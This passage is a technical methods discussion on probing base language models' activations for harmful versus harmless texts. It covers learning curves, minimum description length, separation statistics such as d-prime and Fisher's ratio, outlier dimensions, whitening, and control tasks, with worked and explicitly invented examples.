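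Suppose that base model A scores 99% and base model B scores 97% on the same 200 texts. A has made two errors and B six, a difference of four texts. The case most favourable to A is that B also misclassified both of the texts that A did, so the models disagree on only four texts, all in A's favour. Even then, if the models were equally accurate, all four disagreements would favour the same model one time in eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 97% and 99%, a researcher would need about 770 test texts, assuming that the two models' errors are unrelated.

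A larger test set helps, and so do harder texts, such as harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same wording. A researcher can also make the probe's task harder without changing the texts.

### Learning curves

The simplest way to distinguish models that both score near 100% is to train the probe on fewer texts. Two models that both reach 98% with 240 training texts might reach 90% and 80% with 16. The standard errors are larger at these lower accuracies, between two and three points on 200 test texts, but the gap between the models has grown from zero to ten points.

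Plotting the probe's accuracy against the number of training texts gives a learning curve. If one model's curve rises earlier, its activations make the distinction between harmful and harmless texts easier to learn. The number of texts the probe needs to reach 90% accuracy is a convenient summary of the curve. With so few texts, accuracy depends heavily on which ones are drawn, so it is best to average over perhaps 50 random draws and use the same draws for every model.

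The curve has to start with few enough training texts to show the differences between base models. In a lie-detection experiment on four large language models, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*) varied the data from 100 to 3,000 examples per model and found that more data helped only modestly. If harmful content is similarly easy to learn, most of the difference between base models will appear with fewer than 100 texts.

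### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn the whole curve into one number. They imagine that Alice has the activations and labels for a set of texts, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, she needs very few.

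In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block she uses a plain code, which costs one bit per label when there are two classes. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block until Bob has all the labels. The total length in bits is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y* | *x*), summed over *i* = 1 to *S* − 1

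*K* is the number of classes, *S* the number of blocks, and *t*ᵢ the number of texts in the first *i* blocks. *p*ᵢ(*y* | *x*) is the joint probability that a probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ texts gives to the correct labels in the next block. Each term is therefore a held-out log loss, summed over the block in bits. A correct label adds one bit if the probe gave it a probability of 50%, and about 0.014 bits if the probe gave it 99%.

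In this invented example with 256 texts, the two base models end up almost level:

| Training texts | Texts in the next block | Bits per text, model A | Bits per text, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 128 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Multiplying the bits per label in each block by the number of labels in that block, then summing, gives about 43 bits for A and 64 for B, compared with 256 for the plain code. Most of the difference between A and B comes from the middle blocks, and a single test after full training would have missed it.

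Voita and Titov tested the method on grammar, using ELMo, an early language model with no safety training. When they probed two of its layers for parts of speech, accuracy was 97.48% and 97.31% with one random seed but 97.38% and 97.48% with another, which reversed the ranking. The online codelengths were 96 and 115 kilobits, and their order stayed the same across all five seeds. They also replaced the weights above ELMo's word embeddings with random ones. Accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the codelength grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

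These results support using codelength instead of accuracy when accuracy is near its ceiling, but they come from hundreds of thousands of labelled words and from probes with hidden layers. A harm set may have only a few hundred texts, so the first probes train on a handful of vectors in thousands of dimensions, and their probabilities depend heavily on λ. An overconfident probe can do worse than the plain code, because a correct label takes 3.3 bits to send if the probe gave it a probability of 10%. Alice and Bob need a rule for choosing λ that uses only the labels already sent. The codelength also depends on the order of the texts, so the researcher should average it over many random orders, use the same orders for every model, and keep each family of texts within one block.

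## Scoring by margin and cluster separation

Learning curves and codelengths avoid the ceiling on accuracy by training the probe on fewer texts. Another option is to measure how far apart harmful and harmless texts lie in activation space, because that distance can keep growing after accuracy reaches 100%. It is hard to choose a unit for this distance. Most scores of this kind divide the gap between the classes by some measure of spread, and they differ mainly because they measure the spread in different places.

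### Scores along one direction

When a flat boundary can separate the classes, training a linear support vector machine means finding the shortest weight vector *w* that satisfies *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) ≥ 1 for every training text *x*, where *y* is 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones. The support-vector margin is the width of the gap between the classes, 2/‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. Some papers report half this width.

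Only the texts at the edges of the gap affect the margin. Adding texts can narrow the gap but never widen it, and a single mislabelled text can close it. High-dimensional vectors also produce wide gaps even when the classes don't differ. With 50 texts per class in 2,048 dimensions, and independent noise of variance 1 in each dimension, the gap is about 8.8 units wide if the labels are random. If the true class averages lie 4 units apart, the gap is only about 9.7 units wide. A margin therefore means little until the researcher compares it with the margin for shuffled labels on the same texts.

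Margins also depend on the scale of the activations, which varies widely between models. In three instruction-tuned models, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Typical distances in the Gemma model are therefore 600 to 800 times as large, so its raw margin would be far wider even if it separated the texts no better.

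D-prime avoids this problem because it is a ratio. The researcher projects every text onto a chosen direction, which gives one number per text, and computes

*d*′ = |*m*₁ − *m*₀| / √((*v*₁ + *v*₀)/2)

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the class means of these numbers and *v*₁ and *v*₀ their variances. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the means has an accuracy of Φ(*d*′/2), and the AUROC is Φ(*d*′/√2). Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Without bell curves, the link can break. The dots on a sheet of paper described earlier have a d-prime of only about 0.55, although a straight line sorts them perfectly, because a few distant dots inflate the spread.

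D-prime also depends on the direction. Let Δ again be the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless activations, and let *W* be the within-class covariance matrix, averaged over the two classes. This is a table of the variance of each dimension and of how each pair of dimensions varies together. Fisher's discriminant ratio for a direction *w* is

*J*(*w*) = (*w*·Δ)² / (*w*·*Ww*)

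which is the square of d-prime along *w*. The direction with the highest ratio is *W*⁻¹Δ, known as Fisher's linear discriminant, and the ratio there is Δ·*W*⁻¹Δ.

Some papers use the same name for a ratio that involves no direction. *Emotion2Skill* (2026), for example, divides the total variance between classes by the total variance within them. It argues that this ratio tracks separability when all classes have the same covariance and the variance is equal in every direction, but activations rarely meet both conditions.

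### Scores for the whole cloud

Signal-to-noise separation is almost the same as that second ratio. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, define it as

SNR = ‖Δ‖² / (*V*₁ + *V*₀)

where *V*₁ and *V*₀ are each class's variances summed over all dimensions. For two classes of equal size, the *Emotion2Skill* ratio is exactly half of this. Because the denominator includes every dimension, the score falls when a model varies in ways that have nothing to do with harm.

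The silhouette score is the average of (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*) over all texts, where *a* is a text's mean distance to the other texts in its class and *b* is its mean distance to the texts in the other class. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each class forms a compact cluster. Harmful texts often don't form one. In a set with matched topics, a burglar's post about locks will probably lie closer to a locksmith's post than to a harmful post about fraud. The score would then be near zero even if a single boundary separated harmful from harmless texts on every topic.

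Mean alignment of pair differences is a better score for matched texts. If *x*ᵢ⁺ and *x*ᵢ⁻ are the activations for the harmful and harmless members of pair *i*, the score is the average cosine between Δ and *x*ᵢ⁺ − *x*ᵢ⁻. It is 1 if all the differences point in the same direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that changing which texts are paired alters this score but leaves Δ unchanged. Matching the texts closely helps because whatever they share cancels in the subtraction.

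Manifold capacity measures how few dimensions are needed to keep two classes separable. Bhattarai and Alhanai take each class's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all its points, and project both hulls onto random subspaces. The capacity is 2/*N*, where *N* is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary still separates the projections with high probability. For example, the capacity is 0.1 if 20 dimensions are enough and 0.04 if the classes need 50.

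Cover's formula implies a floor for this score. With 200 texts in general position, a boundary in 99 dimensions can separate half of all possible labellings, so even random labels would give a capacity not far below 0.02. The floor depends on the number of texts, so every model must be scored on the same number.

### Where the scores disagree

Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, each with variance 1 within each class, and the class averages lie 4 units apart. D-prime along Δ is 4, and a cut-off at the midpoint sorts 97.7% of texts correctly. Each class has a total variance of 100, so the signal-to-noise separation is 16/200, or 0.08.

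If one dimension unrelated to harm has a standard deviation of 30, its variance is 900, each class's total variance rises to 999, and the signal-to-noise separation falls to 16/1,998, or 0.008. D-prime and accuracy don't change, because the noisy dimension is at right angles to Δ. The table also includes a third model with no noisy dimension and class averages 6 units apart. The table's values apply to large text sets without matched pairs.

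| Score | Averages 4 apart | Same, with one noisy dimension | Averages 6 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-prime along Δ | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Midpoint accuracy | 97.7% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.99999 |
| Signal-to-noise separation | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.18 |
| Silhouette | 0.04 | below 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Mean alignment of pair differences | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

A signal-to-noise separation of 0.008 can result from one noisy dimension or from a large number of dimensions. A model with 1,000 dimensions, none of them noisy, and the same d-prime of 4 would also score 16/2,000, or 0.008. The noisy dimension should lower manifold capacity much less, since a boundary can ignore one direction if it has about one extra dimension. Pair alignment would recover if the noisy dimension tracked topic and both texts in each pair had the same topic.

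The values in the middle column are also calculated from the exact Δ, which a researcher would have to estimate. With 100 texts per class, the estimate along the noisy dimension is typically off by 30 × √(2/100), or about 4.2 units, which is more than the real difference between the classes. An error that large tilts the estimated direction so far that d-prime on new texts drops to about 0.1 and midpoint accuracy to about 53%. One noisy dimension can therefore bring a difference-of-means probe close to chance, even though the classes are as separable as before.

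The first and third columns show why a distance score is useful. When d-prime rises from 4 to 6, accuracy rises only from 97.7% to 99.9%, which on 300 test texts is a drop from about seven errors to fewer than one. With 150 texts per class and a direction fixed in advance, the standard errors of the two d-primes are about 0.2 and 0.3, so the difference of 2 is well beyond sampling error.

Sadeghi and Becker's data show the same compression. When they transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another, the probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC but only 65–79% of its d-prime. But they calculated d-prime from the AUROC by assuming the scores follow bell curves. When the AUROC is near 1, this conversion magnifies small errors in it, so computing d-prime directly from the projected scores is better.

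### Outlier dimensions

A standard deviation 30 times the normal one is plausible. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations as large as 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30–40. In models with very large activations, including versions of the base model GPT-2, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance in some middle layers. In other models, it took hundreds of directions to reach the same share.

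Researchers distinguish outlier dimensions, which take extreme values for most inputs, from massive activations, which appear only at particular tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined outlier dimensions in the last layer of several models, including the base model Pythia-12B, and traced them to a tendency to predict frequent words. These dimensions are therefore useful to the model, but their function has little to do with harm.

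*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that extreme values in the layer outputs, known as massive activations, cluster at the start token and at tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. A researcher who reads the activations at a final full stop may therefore pick up one of these values. Ending every text with the same mark prevents a false difference between the classes, but the extreme value may still vary from text to text and inflate the spread.

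Averaging over all tokens has a different drawback. If the start token has a value of 8,000 in some dimension and the other tokens are near zero there, the average is about 800 for a text of ten tokens and about 400 for a text of twenty. Text length then becomes a large source of variance, so leaving the start token out of the average is sensible.

Cosines are especially sensitive to dominant dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that removing between one and five of them completely changed which pairs of tokens looked similar. Subtracting the mean activation corrects for a dimension with a large constant value, which pushes every cosine towards 1. It doesn't correct for a dimension with a mean near zero and a huge variance, which still largely determines which cosines are high.

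Outlier dimensions can also dominate concept directions. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) computed difference-of-means directions for negation in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. In two instruction-tuned Gemma models, a single dimension accounted for 84–93% of each direction's squared length. The average cosine between the languages' directions was about 0.96, but setting that dimension to zero reduced it to 0.64 in one model and 0.67 in the other. In a smaller Gemma model, the same change raised the cosine from 0.54 to 0.64, so outliers don't always inflate similarity.

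Removing the dimension changed the share of translations in which steering flipped the negation by at most four percentage points, which makes it hard to argue that the extra similarity was real. This also suggests a quick check for harm directions: listing each dimension's share of squared length before computing any cosines.

### Raw, standardised and whitened activations

Standardising removes differences in scale but helps much less when the noise is correlated. Suppose one measurement responds to both harm and formality, and another to formality alone. Within each class, both measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Harmful texts average 2 units higher than harmless texts on the first measurement, and both classes have the same average on the second.

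The difference of means uses only the first measurement, so d-prime is 2 and midpoint accuracy is 84%. Fisher's discriminant subtracts 0.9 times the second measurement from the first. This cancels most of the variation in formality, raising d-prime to 4.6 and accuracy to 98.9%. The second measurement helps even though its average is the same for both classes. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.74.

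Whitening does this for all dimensions at once. It multiplies each activation vector by *W*^(−½), so that the average within-class variance is 1 in every direction and no two dimensions are correlated. After whitening, the difference between the class means is the best discriminating direction, and its length equals the d-prime of Fisher's discriminant.

The next table gives d-prime on new texts along the difference of means. In the first example, the researcher estimates Δ from 100 texts per class, and the estimate has a typical error along the noisy dimension.

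| Activations | One noisy dimension | Two correlated measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Standardised | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Whitened, with *W* known exactly | 3.8 | 4.6 |

Standardising here means dividing by the standard deviation within the classes. Dividing by the overall standard deviation, as ordinary probe software does, would also shrink the dimension that carries the difference. This shrinkage matters less in real activations if the difference is spread across many dimensions.

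The two directions differ widely in real models. Sadeghi and Becker compared them for truthfulness and sentiment, replacing *W*⁻¹Δ with (*W* + λ*I*)⁻¹Δ, where *I* is the identity matrix and a larger λ brings the direction closer to Δ. The best probes had a λ close to the average within-class variance per dimension. Their AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. If the scores follow bell curves, these values correspond to d-primes of 2.5–2.9 and 0.4–1.7. The two directions had a cosine of 0.25–0.46.

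For harm, the choice may matter less. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, fitted a Fisher discriminant at every layer of four instruction-tuned models to detect harmful prompts. The discriminant beat the difference of means by only 0.5–0.8 points of F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. But their detector combined seven features of the projections from all layers, which could make up for a poor direction at any one layer. The result doesn't show that the two directions are equally good at a single layer, and it may not hold for base models.

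According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the two directions nearly coincide if the spread within the classes is not too uneven across directions, and regularisation then brings them closer still. Outlier dimensions clearly violate this condition.

Whitening is unreliable with few training texts. In 2,048 dimensions, *W* has about two million distinct entries, and a few hundred texts can't determine them. The estimate has no inverse, because the training texts don't vary in many directions. As λ approaches zero, the fitted direction becomes the part of Δ that lies in those directions. Every training text in a class then gets the same score, so d-prime on the training texts is infinite and doesn't measure how well the direction separates new texts. Mohammad and Bayazıt used shrinkage, which mixes the estimate of *W* with a multiple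 of the identity matrix. Without shrinkage, F1 fell by as much as 27 points when training data were scarce.

Whitening also cannot repair a badly chosen text set. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a difference of means can encode topic, writing style or length if the researcher hasn't balanced them. Whitening reduces the influence of style if style varies widely within each class. But if all the harmful texts come from one website and all the harmless ones from another, style may vary little within each class, in which case whitening will magnify the difference in style between the two sites.

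D-prime along a regularised Fisher discriminant is probably the best default for comparing base models. The researcher should estimate the direction and the shrinkage from the training texts and compute d-prime on the held-out ones. Also reporting d-prime along the difference of means, on standardised activations, shows how much of the separation depends on correcting for correlated noise.

### Fisher's ratio across layers

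In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) used a form of Fisher's ratio to study how further training damages a chat model's safety. They averaged the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat over all the tokens of each prompt. At every layer, they divided the distance between the benign and malicious averages by the mean distance of a prompt from its own class average. They didn't square either distance, so outliers affect their ratio less than the squared version. In the 100-dimensional example, their ratio would fall from 0.40 to 0.15, while the squared version falls tenfold.

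The original chat model had higher ratios in its middle and deep layers than in its early ones. Fine-tuning lowered the ratio in most layers, and lowered it more when the training data contained more malicious examples. The model's behaviour also became more harmful, with a harmful score of about 3 after fine-tuning on clean data and about 40 when 5% of the examples were malicious. Tan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning blurs the separation between benign and malicious prompts.

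Their ratio can't establish this, because it falls both when the class averages move closer together and when the activations vary more in directions unrelated to harm. *Refusal Localizes* describes a probe trained on an aligned Llama model and applied unchanged after damaging fine-tuning. Its AUROC stayed between 0.892 and 0.997, although it went as low as 0.750 in a wider set of models. The studies used different prompts and training data, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Measuring both d-prime along the original direction and the total variance would show which change lowered the ratio.

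The pattern across layers could also have other explanations. *Systematic Outliers* found that extreme values persist from the early to the middle layers and fade in the last ones, which could raise a raw ratio late in the network without any better representation of harm. Although *Q-realign* calls Llama-2-7B-Chat "pre-trained", the model has been through safety training, so some of the separation in its deeper layers may reflect refusal, and a base model could have a quite different profile.

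### Entanglement with other concepts

All the scores so far concern harmful and harmless texts alone. Li and colleagues' entanglement measure instead compares the direction for harm with the directions for other concepts. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ|, over all other concepts *j*

Li and colleagues take the absolute value because opposite directions are just as entangled as identical ones. If "harmful" and "gentle" had a cosine of −1, any change to one would change the other by the same amount.

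In their toy transformer, Li and colleagues knew every feature because they had generated the training data themselves, from three repeating processes with four states each. That gives 12 features in 4 dimensions. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*))

which is the source of the minimum of 0.43 mentioned earlier. The well-represented features actually had an entanglement of about 0.8, so the network was far from the most even arrangement.

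Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that *N* is hard to estimate outside such a controlled setting. The formula helps little there, because with 2,048 dimensions the minimum never exceeds 0.022, however many features there are. A researcher has to choose which other concepts to compare against, and the largest cosine among them is only a lower bound on the true entanglement.

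A longer list of concepts raises the largest absolute cosine by chance alone. For a direction in 2,048 dimensions, it is about 0.06 with 100 random directions and about 0.09 with 10,000. *PaCE* (2024) computed absolute similarities among 10,000 concept vectors, so a long list is feasible. But a long list will contain near-synonyms of harm. If it includes "dangerous", the entanglement may be close to 1 simply because the words have similar meanings. The researcher has to decide in advance which concepts count as part of harm and which, such as formality or medicine, a developer would want to leave untouched.

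Two base models can be compared only if the researcher uses the same list, texts and method of fitting directions for both. Even then, the maximum cosine depends on a single pair of concepts and can jump if one direction is badly estimated, so the ten largest cosines are worth reporting. Li and colleagues used probe accuracy instead of this measure when they moved from the toy network to language models.

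### What each statistic detects

| Statistic | What it detects | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Support-vector margin | Width of the empty gap between the closest texts | Scale of the activations, number of texts and dimensions, a single mislabelled text |
| D-prime | Distance between class means along one direction, relative to the spread along it | A poor choice of direction, extreme texts, scoring the training texts |
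| Fisher's ratio at its maximum | Separation along the best direction, after correcting for correlated noise | Too few texts to estimate *W*, style differences that whitening magnifies |
| Signal-to-noise separation | Distance between class means relative to variation of every kind | Outlier dimensions, model width, variation in topic |
| Silhouette score | Whether each class forms one compact cluster | Several kinds of harm in one class, outlier dimensions, model width |
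| Mean alignment of pair differences | Whether harm shifts the activations the same way in every pair | Poorly matched pairs, any other difference that all pairs share, outlier dimensions |
| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions are enough to separate the classes | Number of texts, extreme or mislabelled texts |
| Entanglement | Largest overlap between the harm direction and another known concept's direction | Missing concepts, near-synonyms, length of the list, outlier dimensions |

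## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well without the model having learned much about harm. If the activations only identify the words in a text, a flexible enough probe can learn from the training labels which words go with harm. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this ability by training the same probe on arbitrary labels that it can only memorise.

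### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe uses the activations at one word to predict which of 45 tags, such as "singular noun", applies to it. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe can do well by memorising each word's usual tag, even if the activations contain nothing about the grammar of the sentence.

The control task assigns each distinct word one random tag, drawn to match the overall frequencies of the real tags. If "cat" is assigned "past-tense verb", it keeps that tag in every sentence. The probe has to memorise each word's tag, but the tags it memorises from the training sentences also apply in the test sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

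The table gives percentages for two layers of ELMo. It compares a linear probe with a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with a hidden layer between its input and output.

| Layer | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First | Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| First | Perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
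| Second | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Second | Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The large perceptron learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely changed its accuracy on the real tags but lowered it by 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't help. These results are a good reason to use linear probes, although even the linear probe memorised a lot.

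The first layer has slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its accuracy may be higher because word identities are easier to read from this layer, which is closer to the word embeddings.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Knowing a word's usual tag is part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to penalise a probe for learning it. Similarly, knowing that nerve agents are dangerous is arguably part of understanding harm. But a developer who wants to forecast how a model will handle mildly worded requests needs to know how much of a probe's score comes from such associations.

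### Texts that occur only once

Hewitt and Liang's method relies on the same words appearing repeatedly. A set of harmful and harmless prompts usually contains each prompt only once. If every prompt gets its own random label, the control task is the same as the coin-toss labels described earlier, and control accuracy on new prompts is about 50% for every model and probe. Selectivity is then accuracy minus 50 points, so it ranks the models the same way accuracy does.

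*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shows this with a three-way classification task. Across 13 models, some with post-training and some without, accuracy was between 32.6% and 34.1% on shuffled labels and between 69% and 91% on the real ones. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard probed six models without post-training for whether two countries share a border. All six had 49–52% accuracy on shuffled labels. Word2Vec had slightly lower accuracy than BERT but slightly higher selectivity. This reversal comes from a two-point difference in their control scores and is probably noise.

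Control tasks require something that recurs across inputs, which is easy to overlook. Barez and colleagues leave this out when they describe a control task simply as assigning random labels to inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark one of four random answers, and treats a selectivity above 25 points as evidence that the probe's success isn't an artefact of the type of probe. But if each question occurs only once, any probe will score about 25% on the random answers in held-out data, so this selectivity only means that real accuracy is above about 50%. Belinkov noted in a review that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

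Measuring memorisation on the training prompts instead doesn't help, because Cover's result shows that a probe with more dimensions than prompts can fit any labels perfectly.

### Controls that can generalise

A control task for whole texts must attach random labels to something many texts share, such as a keyword, a topic or a sentence template. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, extended the idea from single words to short sequences. When they probed Pythia base models for the statistics of two- and three-word sequences, they gave each pair or triple a fixed random value.

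*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a similar problem with position. Its probes predict whether an intervention at a given position in a chain of reasoning will succeed, and earlier interventions succeed more often. One control gives each position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. If a probe beats the second control, it must be using more than position. For harm, a researcher could shuffle labels among texts with the same keyword.

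Suppose a researcher has 400 requests, ten built around each of 40 keywords. For half the keywords, such as "poison", eight of the ten requests are harmful. For the other half, such as "ladder", eight of the ten are harmless. A probe that used only the keyword could reach at most 80% accuracy.

For the control task, the researcher labels 20 randomly chosen keywords red and the rest blue, and each request takes the colour of its keyword. Both tasks use the same split, with eight requests per keyword for training and two for testing. The results below are invented:

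| | Base model A | Base model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on harm | 92% | 90% |
| Accuracy on keyword colours | 88% | 70% |
| Selectivity | 4 points | 20 points |
| Accuracy on harm expected from keywords alone | 73% | 62% |

The last row assumes that the probe learns each keyword's usual harm label as well as it learns the colour. For model A, the probe would then predict the usual label 88% of the time and classify 80% of those requests correctly. It would predict the opposite label the other 12% of the time and classify 20% of those requests correctly. Its overall accuracy would be 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20, or about 73%.

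How to interpret a control score depends on how closely the keyword and the real label are linked in the text set. Model A achieved 92% accuracy with a selectivity of only 4 points, yet memorised keywords alone would leave it 19 points short of that accuracy. Keywords alone could explain 88 of the 92 points, as the low selectivity suggests, if every keyword had only harmful or only harmless requests.

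The researcher should average the control score over perhaps 50 random colourings, because some will resemble the real labels by chance. The test requests must also use keywords from the training set, because control accuracy falls back to 50% if the researcher holds out whole keywords.

A control is informative only if the feature it relies on could help with the real task. In the set of 150 families described earlier, every topic has equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. If a probe scored 90% on harm and 98% on random topic labels, its selectivity would be −8 points, but this wouldn't count against the model, because knowing the topic doesn't help predict harm.

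Control labels can also provide directions for comparison. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether further training moves a base model's harm direction unusually far. Tsatsos split eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in all 35 possible ways and computed a difference-of-means direction for each split. Training on another model's written reasoning turned the harm direction by 30 to 35 degrees in four model families, and it turned the control directions by similar amounts. Without the controls, the rotation might have looked like a change specific to how the models represent harm.

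### Permuted labels

Shuffling the labels of unique texts can reveal mistakes in the procedure, though it is useless for ranking models. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the training labels and leaves the test labels unchanged. This tests whether a probe's success depends on the match between activations and labels, or whether label balance and the fitting procedure can produce it alone. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that success on random labels indicates a leak, usually in the standardisation or the data split.

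Shuffling labels individually won't reveal near-duplicates across the training and test sets, because the copies receive unrelated labels. A better check is to give every text in a family the same random label. If the probe then scores well above 50%, some families probably appear in both sets.

Repeating the shuffle also shows how high a score can go by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels 999 times and repeats the whole procedure each time, including the choice of layer. If *k* of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/1,000. Refitting the probe each time is important. In Braun's simulations of data with no real effect, resampling the test items with a fixed probe gave false positives up to 8.7% of the time, against a target of 5%. Permutation with refitting kept the rate between 2% and 2.5%.

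If each token counts as a separate example, as in Shah and colleagues' probes, the shuffle must give all the tokens of a text the same label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly swaps whole sequences of labels between texts when labels vary along a sequence. On a two-way task, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

### Untrained networks

Probing an untrained network of the same design shows how well the probe can do without anything learned in pretraining. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tried this with GPT-2. On part-of-speech tagging, a logistic regression probe scored 89.6% on the trained network and 38.8% after all the weights were reset to random values. Always guessing the most common tag scored 12.6%. Even random layers preserve a good deal of information about the input tokens, so chance accuracy of 50% is too low a baseline for a harm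 probe.

The floor also depends on which weights the researcher resets. Hewitt and Liang, like Voita and Titov, randomised only the layers above ELMo's trained word embeddings, and a linear probe still reached 96.3%. Comparing this partial reset with a full one on harmful texts would help show where a probe's accuracy comes from. With all the weights reset, the probe can still learn that "bomb" often appears in harmful texts. With trained embeddings, it may also generalise from "bomb" to "grenade", because their vectors are probably similar. Any further gain in the full base model comes from its trained layers.

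*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses a random projection to compress the activations at each layer to 64 random combinations of the original dimensions. Doing this for every base model would give all the probes the same number of inputs, even if the models differ in width, without systematically discarding directions that vary little.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues change the activations instead of the labels. A control function *c* replaces each activation vector *R* with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word at that position. The gain is the extra information that the full activations give about the label *T*:

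*G* = H(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the label after seeing *R*. Researchers estimate each term by training a probe and measuring its log loss on held-out data.

Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT, an early language model, in eleven languages. In English, a word's part of speech carries 3.61 bits of uncertainty. BERT's activations reduced that uncertainty to 0.23 bits, and fixed word vectors from fastText, a simpler system, reduced it to 0.39, so the gain was only 0.16 bits. The gain was positive in just five of the eleven languages. In theory it can't be negative, but estimates of it can be, because probes learn imperfectly from limited data.

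For harm, the control function could replace a text's activations with the average of the model's own word embeddings. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. If 0.15 bits remain given the activations and 0.50 given the averaged embeddings, the gain is 0.35 bits. The gain measures how much the model's layers add to the meanings of the separate words, for example by using word order.

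Pimentel and colleagues also point out that if different texts always produce different activations, the activations contain all the information in the text. A perfect probe would then find the same amount of information about harm in every base model, even an untrained one. Comparisons between models therefore depend on how easily a limited probe can extract the information, so the researcher has to use the same kind of probe and the same amount of training data for every model.

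Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent, because their errors differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe. Their experiments support this claim less well than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They call this high agreement because it is close to the correlation between accuracy and log-loss versions of the same control, but that correlation is also low. These results don't justify assuming that one criterion can replace the other.

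### Probe error reduction

Selectivity subtracts accuracies, which doesn't work for a probe that predicts a quantity. Liétard and colleagues therefore use probe error reduction, which is

1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better on the real task than on the control task scores 0. A small neural network that predicted the coordinates of cities scored 0.42 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for Word2Vec, an older set of fixed word vectors. The same measure would suit a probe that predicts how severe a harm is on a scale from 1 to 10.

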